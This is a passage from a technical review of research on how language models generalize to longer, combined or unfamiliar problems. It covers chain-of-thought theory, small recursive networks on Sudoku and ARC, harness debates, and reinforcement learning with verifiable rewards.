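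Accuracy also dropped sharply on maps whose shortest route required many directions or many turns. Fine-tuning on more such maps recovered much of the loss, as training on longer paths had in Tong and colleagues' experiments.

### Tracing answers back to pretraining text

Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) examined what large models draw on when they solve ordinary problems, which the experiments above do not show. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they started from a model's output and estimated which pretraining documents had influenced it. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and searched 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining data.

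For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. For three kinds of simple mathematics problem, a document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same kind. The most influential documents often showed how to carry out a procedure, for instance with a formula or code. If a model were looking up stored answers to the mathematics problems, each problem should depend on its own documents, as the factual questions did.

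This suggests that reasoning depends on how well the training data cover methods. A model may do a particular calculation well despite few examples of it in the training text, if that text often explains the method. The evidence comes from simple mathematics and a sample of the pretraining data, so it does not show how far a method learned this way extends to unfamiliar problems. It is consistent with *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), in which researchers trained models on abstract, algorithmic data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training helped the models gain more from the later training.

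### How errors on familiar steps add up

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, November 2026) presents a theoretical result about models that have been trained on every kind of step in a task but never on the complete task. In one example, a model that can translate English into French and French into German has to translate English into German.

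The core of the argument is short. Let eᵢ be the chance that the model gets step i wrong when everything before it is right. The final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, and before the first wrong step everything was right. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T,

where T is the number of steps. The error on an unseen task thus has a limit that depends only on errors that one can measure on familiar steps. The paper's own version uses the loss from training instead of error rates, which multiplies the sum by a factor that grows with the number of tokens in each step but not with the number of steps.

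The sum still grows with the number of steps, because every step adds a term. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the limit is 10% for ten steps and 50% for fifty. The paper constructs a task in which every error reaches the final answer, so no general argument of this kind can avoid the growth. More training data reduces only part of the limit. With T steps and n examples of each, the part due to having too few examples grows in proportion to √(T/n), more slowly than the number of steps, because the same model performs every step and learns from all the examples together. The errors that even the best available model would make on each step still add up.

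The text that the model has written so far must also contain everything the model needs for the next step. If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the limit gains another term for each step to measure that difference.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on five string operations, such as reversing or rotating, using a six-symbol alphabet. The models that wrote out their steps restated the current string and the remaining operations at each step.

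| Training examples | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

If the error rate per step were constant, the 91.8% on three steps in the first row would imply about 77% on nine, but the actual figure was 22.3%. The steps probably became less familiar as the problems grew, since a model trained on single steps had never seen a list of nine remaining operations.

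These results differ sharply from the Arizona State ones, although both tasks involve operations on strings. In the Arizona State study, Qwen3-14B scored below 0.3% on three steps after training on two, while here the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 91.8% on three steps after training on one. Model size cannot explain the difference. It more likely arose because the second study used more operations and had the model keep a record of the string and the remaining operations. Without this record, average accuracy on seven steps fell from 85.4% to 67.6% in the versions of the experiment where one operation had appeared only in single-step examples.

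### More coverage or endless patching

There is strong evidence that these failures occur mainly because the training data cover too few kinds of examples. Adding a few longer routes, a few new pairs of operations or the same facts stated in reverse fixed most of the failures without any change to the architecture. In SCAN, too, adding thirty-two examples with "jump" produced most of the improvement. A network that was inherently unable to represent the rule could not have improved so much with so little data.

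Critics call this patching. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments supply some of the best evidence for coverage, argue that fine-tuning slightly enlarges the region in which a model works but leaves it just as unable to go beyond that region. Zhao told VentureBeat that relying on fine-tuning alone risks "a cycle of constant patching as new OOD scenarios emerge". The repair of the shortest-path models is an example. Adding paths of 32 and 34 moves to their training data put 30 moves within the range of lengths they had trained on, so their success at 30 moves does not show that they had learned to extend a route to any length.

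The objection is weaker when a repair helps with problems unlike the added examples. Liang and colleagues reached 90.4% on nine-step problems after training on 1,333 shorter examples. Five operations allow nearly two million sequences of nine, so the examples cannot have covered the test sequences one by one. Qwen3-4B's pretraining may have contributed, since nobody outside Alibaba knows what it contained, but the version without written steps had the same pretraining and scored 5.7%. The repair by Lampinen and colleagues also goes beyond patching by hand, because a model generated the missing statements.

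Whether coverage is practical therefore depends on whether a model can combine the pieces it knows. If it can, a developer needs examples of each piece and a modest number of combinations. Otherwise, the number of combinations to cover multiplies with every added step, and no dataset can include them all. One way to find out is to fine-tune a model to fix one failure, then test it on a related problem left out of the fine-tuning data. In one such test, Llama 3.1 8B failed AIW Extended after Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned it on their question about Alice's brother.

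Patching may be good enough for a company that uses a model for a fixed set of tasks, since the company can test for gaps and add data to fill them. It helps much less with problems nobody anticipated, because someone has to know about a gap before they can fill it.

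## Whether the transformer architecture sets the limit, 2023–2026

Some critics think that patching can never be enough because the transformer itself sets the limit. Whether they are right depends on whether some setting of a transformer's weights would solve the task, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the data supports the right rule by including examples on which wrong rules fail. More data cannot help if no suitable weights exist, but better data or a better training method might help if they exist and training misses them.

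### How many steps fit between two tokens

A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once but needs the previous layer's output, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform one after another before it produces its next token. A longer problem requires more work, but the number of layers stays the same.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what follows from this. Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time.

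| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C E A D B |

Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states, can track the swaps with 120 states. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. With five or more cups, tracking swaps is as hard as simulating any finite automaton, which most theorists believe lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no single transformer can name the final arrangement for series of every length without writing anything down, even with ideal weights.

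Writing the row after each swap removes the obstacle, because the model then needs only the latest row and the next swap to produce the next row. The text serves as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
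| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, including tracking swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

A transformer with no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result that a chain of thought lets a network with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

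These proofs concern idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, assume that attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, can pick out exactly the right tokens and ignore the rest. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

The limit on immediate answers is also looser in practice than it sounds. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, and any two rearrangements combine into another, so a network could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps, and twenty would cover more than a million. If each round took three layers, a sixty-layer network could in principle track a million swaps without writing anything. The theorem rules out a network that works at every length, which is a much stronger requirement than working at the lengths people test.

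The theorem also does not explain the puzzle failures of 2025, since the reasoning models that failed on the Tower of Hanoi and on DeepRD's networks could write thousands of tokens before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² written steps are enough to decide whether a network of one-way links connects two points, which is close to the task in DeepRD. The theorem is more relevant to models that must answer immediately.

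### Which methods training finds

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2023) studied whether training leads a transformer to a general method when one exists. They trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks and tested them on longer examples.

| Worked on longer examples | Failed on longer examples |
|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Adding two numbers |
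| Finding the most frequent symbol | Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) |
| Sorting | Copying a sequence made of only two symbols |
| Copying a sequence with no repeated symbols | |

A model trained to count through sequences of up to 50 numbers did so almost perfectly on sequences of 100. On addition and parity, the models did no better than chance when a problem was five or more tokens longer than any in training.

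Results on the two copying tasks differed because only one requires the model to track its exact position. If no symbol repeats, the model can find the last symbol it copied in the prompt and write the one that follows. If the sequence contains only a's and b's, either letter may follow an "a", so the model has to do arithmetic on positions to know how far it has got. Zhou and colleagues argue that position encodings learned at one range of lengths support simple comparisons, such as which of two tokens came earlier, but do not naturally support this arithmetic at greater lengths. They had shifted the training examples around the context window so that every position received some training, which makes unfamiliar positions an unlikely explanation for the failures.

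This may also be why relative position embeddings, which spare the network from calculating distances between digits, did much better than absolute ones in Jelassi and colleagues' addition experiments.

To predict which tasks would generalize, Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L, a small programming language for the operations that a transformer performs easily. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer. The language has no loops, because a network of fixed depth cannot repeat a step indefinitely, and it forbids most arithmetic on positions. They conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer problems if three conditions hold:

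- a single transformer can solve the task at every length
- the solution is a short RASP-L program
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer problems.

The conjecture would be of little use if it only sorted results already known, so the researchers used it to decide how to repair addition. They labelled the digits with letters, which let the model match digits by label instead of calculating positions. They also had the model write the answer backwards, so that it could work out each carry from the digit it had just written. In this format, 34,825 + 6,071 becomes

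a3 b4 c8 d2 e5 + a0 b6 c0 d7 e1 > e6 d9 c8 b0 a4.

After training on sums of more than 40 digits, most of the models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran the whole length of the sum. Models that had the labels but wrote the answer in its usual order failed on carries longer than those in training, but succeeded when the training sums included carries of every length. Performance on parity improved when the model wrote a running record of whether the count so far was odd or even.

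However, written steps do not always help. They made the models worse at finding the most frequent symbol, as the conjecture predicted, because the steps were harder to produce than the answer. This is a reason to doubt any general claim about chains of thought that ignores what the chain contains.

As in the coverage experiments, the same architecture succeeded or failed depending on its training examples, and in this case also on their format. But people had to design the formats that helped, and going from 40 digits to 50 is a modest extension, given that a child can apply the same rule to any number of digits.

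The conjecture is less secure than the experiments. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program may exist without being easy to learn, since a large network starts training with many computations mixed together at random. The "hard" category is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues put tasks there when they could not write a simple program for them, and someone else might find one. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that trained models contain these programs.

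Changing the architecture can also help training find a general method. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on longer problems from a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. The loop repeats computation inside the network, as a chain of thought does in text. Tasks that suit this design include copying, parity and addition, according to the paper.

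### Small recursive networks on Sudoku and ARC

Two networks from 2025 attracted attention because they used such loops and beat far larger language models on some puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million parameters, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They call chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution" and want the network to reason internally instead. Most of them work for Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company with a commercial interest in HRM's success.

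HRM has a fast module that updates its internal state several times for each update of a slow module. After a few of these cycles, HRM produces a complete answer, then repeats the process from its current internal state, for up to 16 rounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates in *Less is More* that this repetition gives HRM an effective depth of 384 layers, though each module has four.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps the question x, a current answer y and numerical rather than verbal working notes z. It updates z six times using x, y and z, then updates y using z, and repeats both steps. The table compares HRM and TRM with an ordinary transformer that had the same training as HRM, and with two reasoning models from early 2025. In the ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer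 a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5–19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
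| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | Undisclosed | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |

The Sudokus are very hard, and a good solver program has to abandon an average of 22 guesses on each. But the small networks, HRM and TRM, trained on 1,000 puzzles from the same collection as the test, each in about 1,000 shuffled versions, so the test was in distribution for them. The language models had no special training on these puzzles. The HRM and TRM scores show that small networks can learn a difficult search from few puzzles, but they are almost no evidence of how well the networks reason on unfamiliar problems.

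The comparison with the ordinary transformer is fairer, because it had the same data as HRM. Even when Wang and colleagues gave the transformer 3.8 million puzzles, it solved only 16.9%, while HRM solved nearly all. This would be expected if a search with many dead ends needs more successive steps than eight layers allow. But the transformer had to answer immediately, so a more informative comparison would train one on the same puzzles with the search written out.

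HRM is also a strange argument for abandoning the transformer, because both of its modules consist of transformer layers, which it runs repeatedly. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, so its depth is fixed too. The theoretical limit on immediate answers therefore still applies, although HRM has many more steps available.

### Where the gains came from

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, checked HRM on puzzles it keeps off the web. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The score on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test, was still impressive for such a small network. The analysts then changed one part of HRM at a time.

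Replacing the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, but keeping the repeated rounds, lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The hierarchy that gave the model its name therefore contributed little. The rounds mattered far more. Allowing one round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Much of this benefit came from training, since a model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than hierarchy, based on earlier analyses.

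Whether the architecture explains HRM's success therefore depends on whether the repeated rounds count as architecture. They change how the network computes an answer, but they also let it learn many more times from each example.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's changes to TRM allow a similar comparison on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version of TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best version | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks instead of one | 82.4% |
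| Four layers with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With attention | 74.7% |
| Far fewer repetitions | 73.7% |
| Learning only from the end of each cycle | 56.5% |

The last row changes only how the network learns from its errors, not its architecture, yet it removes almost all of TRM's advantage over HRM. Removing attention raised the Sudoku score by almost 13 points, but the network then solved no mazes, so a design that suits a small grid with fixed rules may be useless elsewhere. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because a larger network would overfit small datasets, but admits to having no theory that explains it.

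Each ARC puzzle has an identification code, and both networks learn during training to associate that code with a transformation, rather than inferring a new rule from the examples as a person would. ARC Prize found that HRM can attempt only puzzles whose codes it has already trained on. Its developers had trained it on the worked examples of the test puzzles, though not the answers to the test questions. This is legitimate, but it amounts to retraining the network for each new set of puzzles. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the test puzzles' examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, down from 41%.

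Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same dependence in a public version of TRM. With the wrong code, its score fell from 40% to zero. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle contributed almost 11 of the 40 points. The model scored 38.25% after the first of its repeated steps and 40.5% after the last, so this version did little extended reasoning at test time.

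Large language models later overtook both networks on ARC. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The repeated refinement that helped HRM has also proved useful outside the network. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that all the top systems in the 2025 ARC Prize competition generated, checked and corrected answers in some form of loop.

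Some companies still present the Sudoku scores as proof of a structural limit. In TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, the chief executive of Pathway, which is developing a rival architecture, argues that transformers cannot keep several possible solutions open or return from a dead end without putting every thought into words. It is roughly true that ordinary transformers must write out their search to backtrack, but the theory gives no reason why doing so should fail. The article also cites the zero scores of R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini as evidence about "today's most advanced models", although all three date from early 2025.

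### Marcus, LeCun and the case for scale

Marcus draws a different conclusion from the success of recent systems. He has long argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a computer to follow. In a November 2026 interview, he claimed that the industry had already built them. As evidence, he pointed to the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Infobae quotes him as saying that everyone now does this "but nobody wants to admit it" (translated from Spanish). He attributes this reluctance to pride and to the ease of raising money with a simple story about scale.

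The accusation of secrecy is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about designing harnesses. His technical point is stronger. In 2024, OpenAI tested how reliably a model could produce answers in an exact format. With training alone, the model succeeded 93% of the time, and it reached 100% only when ordinary code prevented it from writing anything else. Infobae gives the example of a refund assistant, which may fail to follow an instruction never to pay more than $500 but cannot exceed a limit set in the payment program.

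The results on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, are more relevant to unfamiliar problems, which are a separate matter from reliability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its memory features. That 35-point difference came from the surrounding software, which supports Marcus. But the best score with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and November 2026, and that improvement came from the models. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, said that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

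Part of the disagreement is over what "symbolic" means. In the 1990s Marcus argued that a mind needs variables and rules that apply to any value of them. Infobae quotes him as now saying that symbolic AI is really computer programming. By that definition, almost any practical use of a neural network is a hybrid, and one can't infer what the network lacks from the existence of harnesses. Marcus does not seem satisfied with these hybrids, since he calls the additions patches and says the field has to start again.

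His view would lose much of its support if a model with no tools and only a minimal harness reliably applied newly invented rules to problems far longer than any in its training. It would gain support if a good harness helped later models as much as earlier ones on problems that require new rules rather than longer memory.

LeCun thinks language models learn to predict the wrong thing. He wants systems that learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state of the world and a possible action. The system could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In his design, the predictions keep what matters for the decision and leave out details nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds such systems, so he too has a commercial interest.

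LeCun's argument is more about training and planning than about the transformer, which can be a component of a world model. Good scores on unfamiliar games count slightly against his argument, because a player has to anticipate the effects of its actions, but a game on a small grid is far simpler than a kitchen. A language model that planned reliably in unfamiliar physical settings without a separate world model would be stronger evidence against it. The argument would also be weaker if systems built to his design failed in unfamiliar situations as often as language models with similar amounts of data and computing power.

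Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects more from scale, and his company's business depends on large models. In February 2026, according to Infobae, he restated a hypothesis from 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the length of training. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, however, 76% of 475 specialists thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey came before most of the recent improvement on ARC.

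The hypothesis would be weakened if larger models kept failing at a task despite dense coverage in their training data, while a different design learned it from the same data. In a small example, HRM outperformed an ordinary transformer when both were trained on 3.8 million Sudokus, but neither network could write out its steps. Nobody has run a comparable test at the scale of the leading models. Their recent progress is no substitute for one, because developers have increased scale, changed training methods and improved harnesses at the same time.

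## What reinforcement learning adds, 2025–2026

Among those changes, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did the most to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models. It probably accounts for much of the progress in mathematics and programming since late 2024, but it is less clear what the models learn from it. They may acquire new methods, or only become more reliable at methods they picked up in pretraining. If they only become more reliable, RLVR offers little help with problems the pretrained model could not solve at all.

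### How a model learns from its own attempts

Many of the experiments use a procedure called GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, perhaps 16. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

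Training makes every token of that attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Nobody checks the individual steps, so a mistaken step in an attempt that reaches the right answer also becomes more probable.

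If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before this kind of training can help.

### Why a higher score need not mean a new ability

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@100 is 87%. Training might raise p to 60%, which would matter a great deal to users. But someone willing to sample 100 answers and able to recognize a correct one could probably have found the solution before training.

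Averages over many problems can also hide worse performance on some of them. In a hypothetical example, training concentrates the model on one kind of solution, which works for problem A but not for problem B.

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

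Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly using the Qwen2.5 family. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the test problems with 128 attempts at each. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

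A model given enough attempts will guess some answers correctly. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems. The programming results showed the same pattern, and they are also hard to explain by guessing because a program has to pass every test.

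The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not extend its reasoning beyond the base model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed, presumably because R1 supplied methods that the smaller model lacked.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. A small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each, it solved all 29. But they also found that much longer training could modestly improve reasoning in ways that did not look like better use of existing skills.

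A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that reasoning ability after reinforcement learning is "bounded by the base model" is only interesting for a practical number of attempts, because a base model that succeeds once in a billion attempts does not have the ability in any useful sense.

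### Problems that the base model never solved

Several researchers replied that the training runs had been too short or badly designed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. Its scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large for a small model, but they do not by themselves answer Yue and colleagues, who never disputed that RLVR raises scores.

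Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, addressed the objection by choosing problems that the base model could not solve. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

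Qwen3-4B failed all 12,800 attempts at this family of puzzles (128 at each of 100 test puzzles), so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary RLVR failed too, because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally produced a complete solution, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

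This is good evidence against a strict form of the bound. Each stage of training made slightly better programs more probable, and the model eventually found solutions that it would almost never have produced at the start. But the method depends on a reward for partial progress, which programming tests easily provide, while the final answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. The test puzzles also came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so the result shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar kind of problem from practice but leaves open whether it can solve one without practice.

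The two findings are compatible. RLVR mainly improves reliability on problems the base model sometimes solves. On problems the base model never solves, RLVR does nothing by default but can teach a new procedure if someone designs suitable intermediate rewards.

### Harder, combined and disguised problems

A procedure learned in this way may still work only on the training problems. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested this with 40 templates that generate mathematics problems and their answers. It defined three kinds of test, adapted from the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

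| Test | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a dodecagon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a given set of letters can form | Count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters |

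The compositional example is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factors into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second into (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. A solver has to see that the idea of a common divisor applies to polynomials as well as numbers.

In the transformative example, the method that worked in training goes through the cases one by one, according to how often each letter appears. When n is unspecified, the cases can't all be listed. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

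For each test, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 problems. Training on the two easiest levels of a template usually also helped on the next level. On Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on the trained levels and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on the trained levels but only eight on harder problems. Gains also shrank on levels further from the trained ones. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%, but even training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%.

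Models improved much less at combining skills than at the separate skills. In one setting, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose nearly 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about six points or less. Problems combining common divisors with polynomial roots showed no improvement. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one skill in these pairs with a similar one, the gain shrank, and when they replaced both, it often vanished, so the gain apparently depended on skills closely related to the combined problem.

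On the transformative tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The largest gain was ten points, and it came from the old method, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems. On one set of problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar version but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the version that called for a different approach. Training had made the model more likely to use the familiar method even where it no longer suited the problem.

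Sampling more answers did not enable stronger models to solve harder problems either. Given up to 32 attempts, leading models of early 2025 approached 100% on the easy levels of problems about distributing letters among containers, but scored zero at level 6. Length is unlikely to explain the failures, because a program that stores intermediate results needs to track only 36 states for one of those problems.

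OMEGA did not test adding a few examples of the missing combination, the remedy that worked in most of the coverage experiments. Sun and colleagues accept that extra data might patch many of these failures, but argue that patches could hide a deeper weakness. OMEGA also used 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1,000 problems at a time. *RL Grokking Recipe*, which used different problems and longer training, found solid gains on recombined skills, so OMEGA's weak compositional result may depend on its setup. Both studies found that RLVR did little for problems that require a new approach.

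### When a good method gives way to guessing

A model can also fail to use a suitable method that it has learned. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B an output and the code of the function that produced it, and asked for several inputs that give that output. The functions turn one string of digits into another. One replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, pairing the last digit with the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all give the output 22.

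A solver can find the inputs by deriving them from the code or by guessing whole strings and checking them. After RLVR on 18 functions, the model scored over 90% on six others and derived its answers in 85% of cases. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems required more answers. When the outputs were longer, or when the function changed the length of the string, the model derived its answers less than half the time. It usually failed by trying one candidate after another until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%.

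The model had learned the better method, so a lack of ability alone does not explain why it used a worse one. It also had not found a way to cheat the automatic check. Before the model had written any reasoning, a simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to predict, better than chance, which method it would choose. The choice seems to have depended partly on how the model initially processed the problem.

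The remedy was to make half of the training problems ones with exactly one solution, for instance a function that reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. These problems are no harder to solve by derivation, and they look less like the test, which asks for several answers. But they make guessing far less rewarding. Pang and Wang measure the information needed to find a solution as

D = log₂(number of candidates / number of correct answers).

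A five-digit string has 100,000 candidates. D is about 10 bits if 100 of them are correct and 16.6 bits if only one is. Rejecting a complete guess removes one candidate, while working out one digit from the code removes nine tenths of them. When only one string is correct, a model that earns the reward has almost certainly derived the answer, so training reinforces derivation even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

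Over three runs, the mixed training raised the use of derivation on length-changing functions from 48.3% to 93.3%, and accuracy from 5.3% to 21.7%. Accuracy on the original kind of problem hardly changed. Adding more functions with many solutions did not produce these gains, so greater variety alone does not explain them. Accuracy was still low, and since the model now nearly always derived its answers, most of the remaining failures must have come from carrying out the method badly. Training with three single-solution problems for every ordinary one produced even more derivation but lower accuracy, partly because of arithmetic errors.

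The experiment needs a model that is neither too weak nor too strong for the training task, so Pang and Wang excluded Llama 3.1 8B, which reached only 27.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. It is unknown whether leading models abandon good methods in the same way. For the coverage view, the result suggests that training data should include problems on which bad methods fail, as well as problems that resemble the test.

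### Practice in basic forms of inference

If methods matter more than subject matter, training on pure logic should help models answer ordinary questions. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, using about 16,000 symbolic problems that require no knowledge of the world. They used supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by larger models, not reinforcement learning.

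There were three types of problem. For deduction, the model had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, it had to find the next number in a sequence. For abduction, which means reasoning backwards to the most plausible explanation, it had to find which starting facts could make a given conclusion true. The researchers then tested the models on questions in ordinary language, including detective stories and fact-checks of claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The table gives the best average scores.

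| Training problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Induction | 57.6% | 69.5% |
| Abduction | 56.8% | 69.3% |
| All three | 56.1% | 69.0% |

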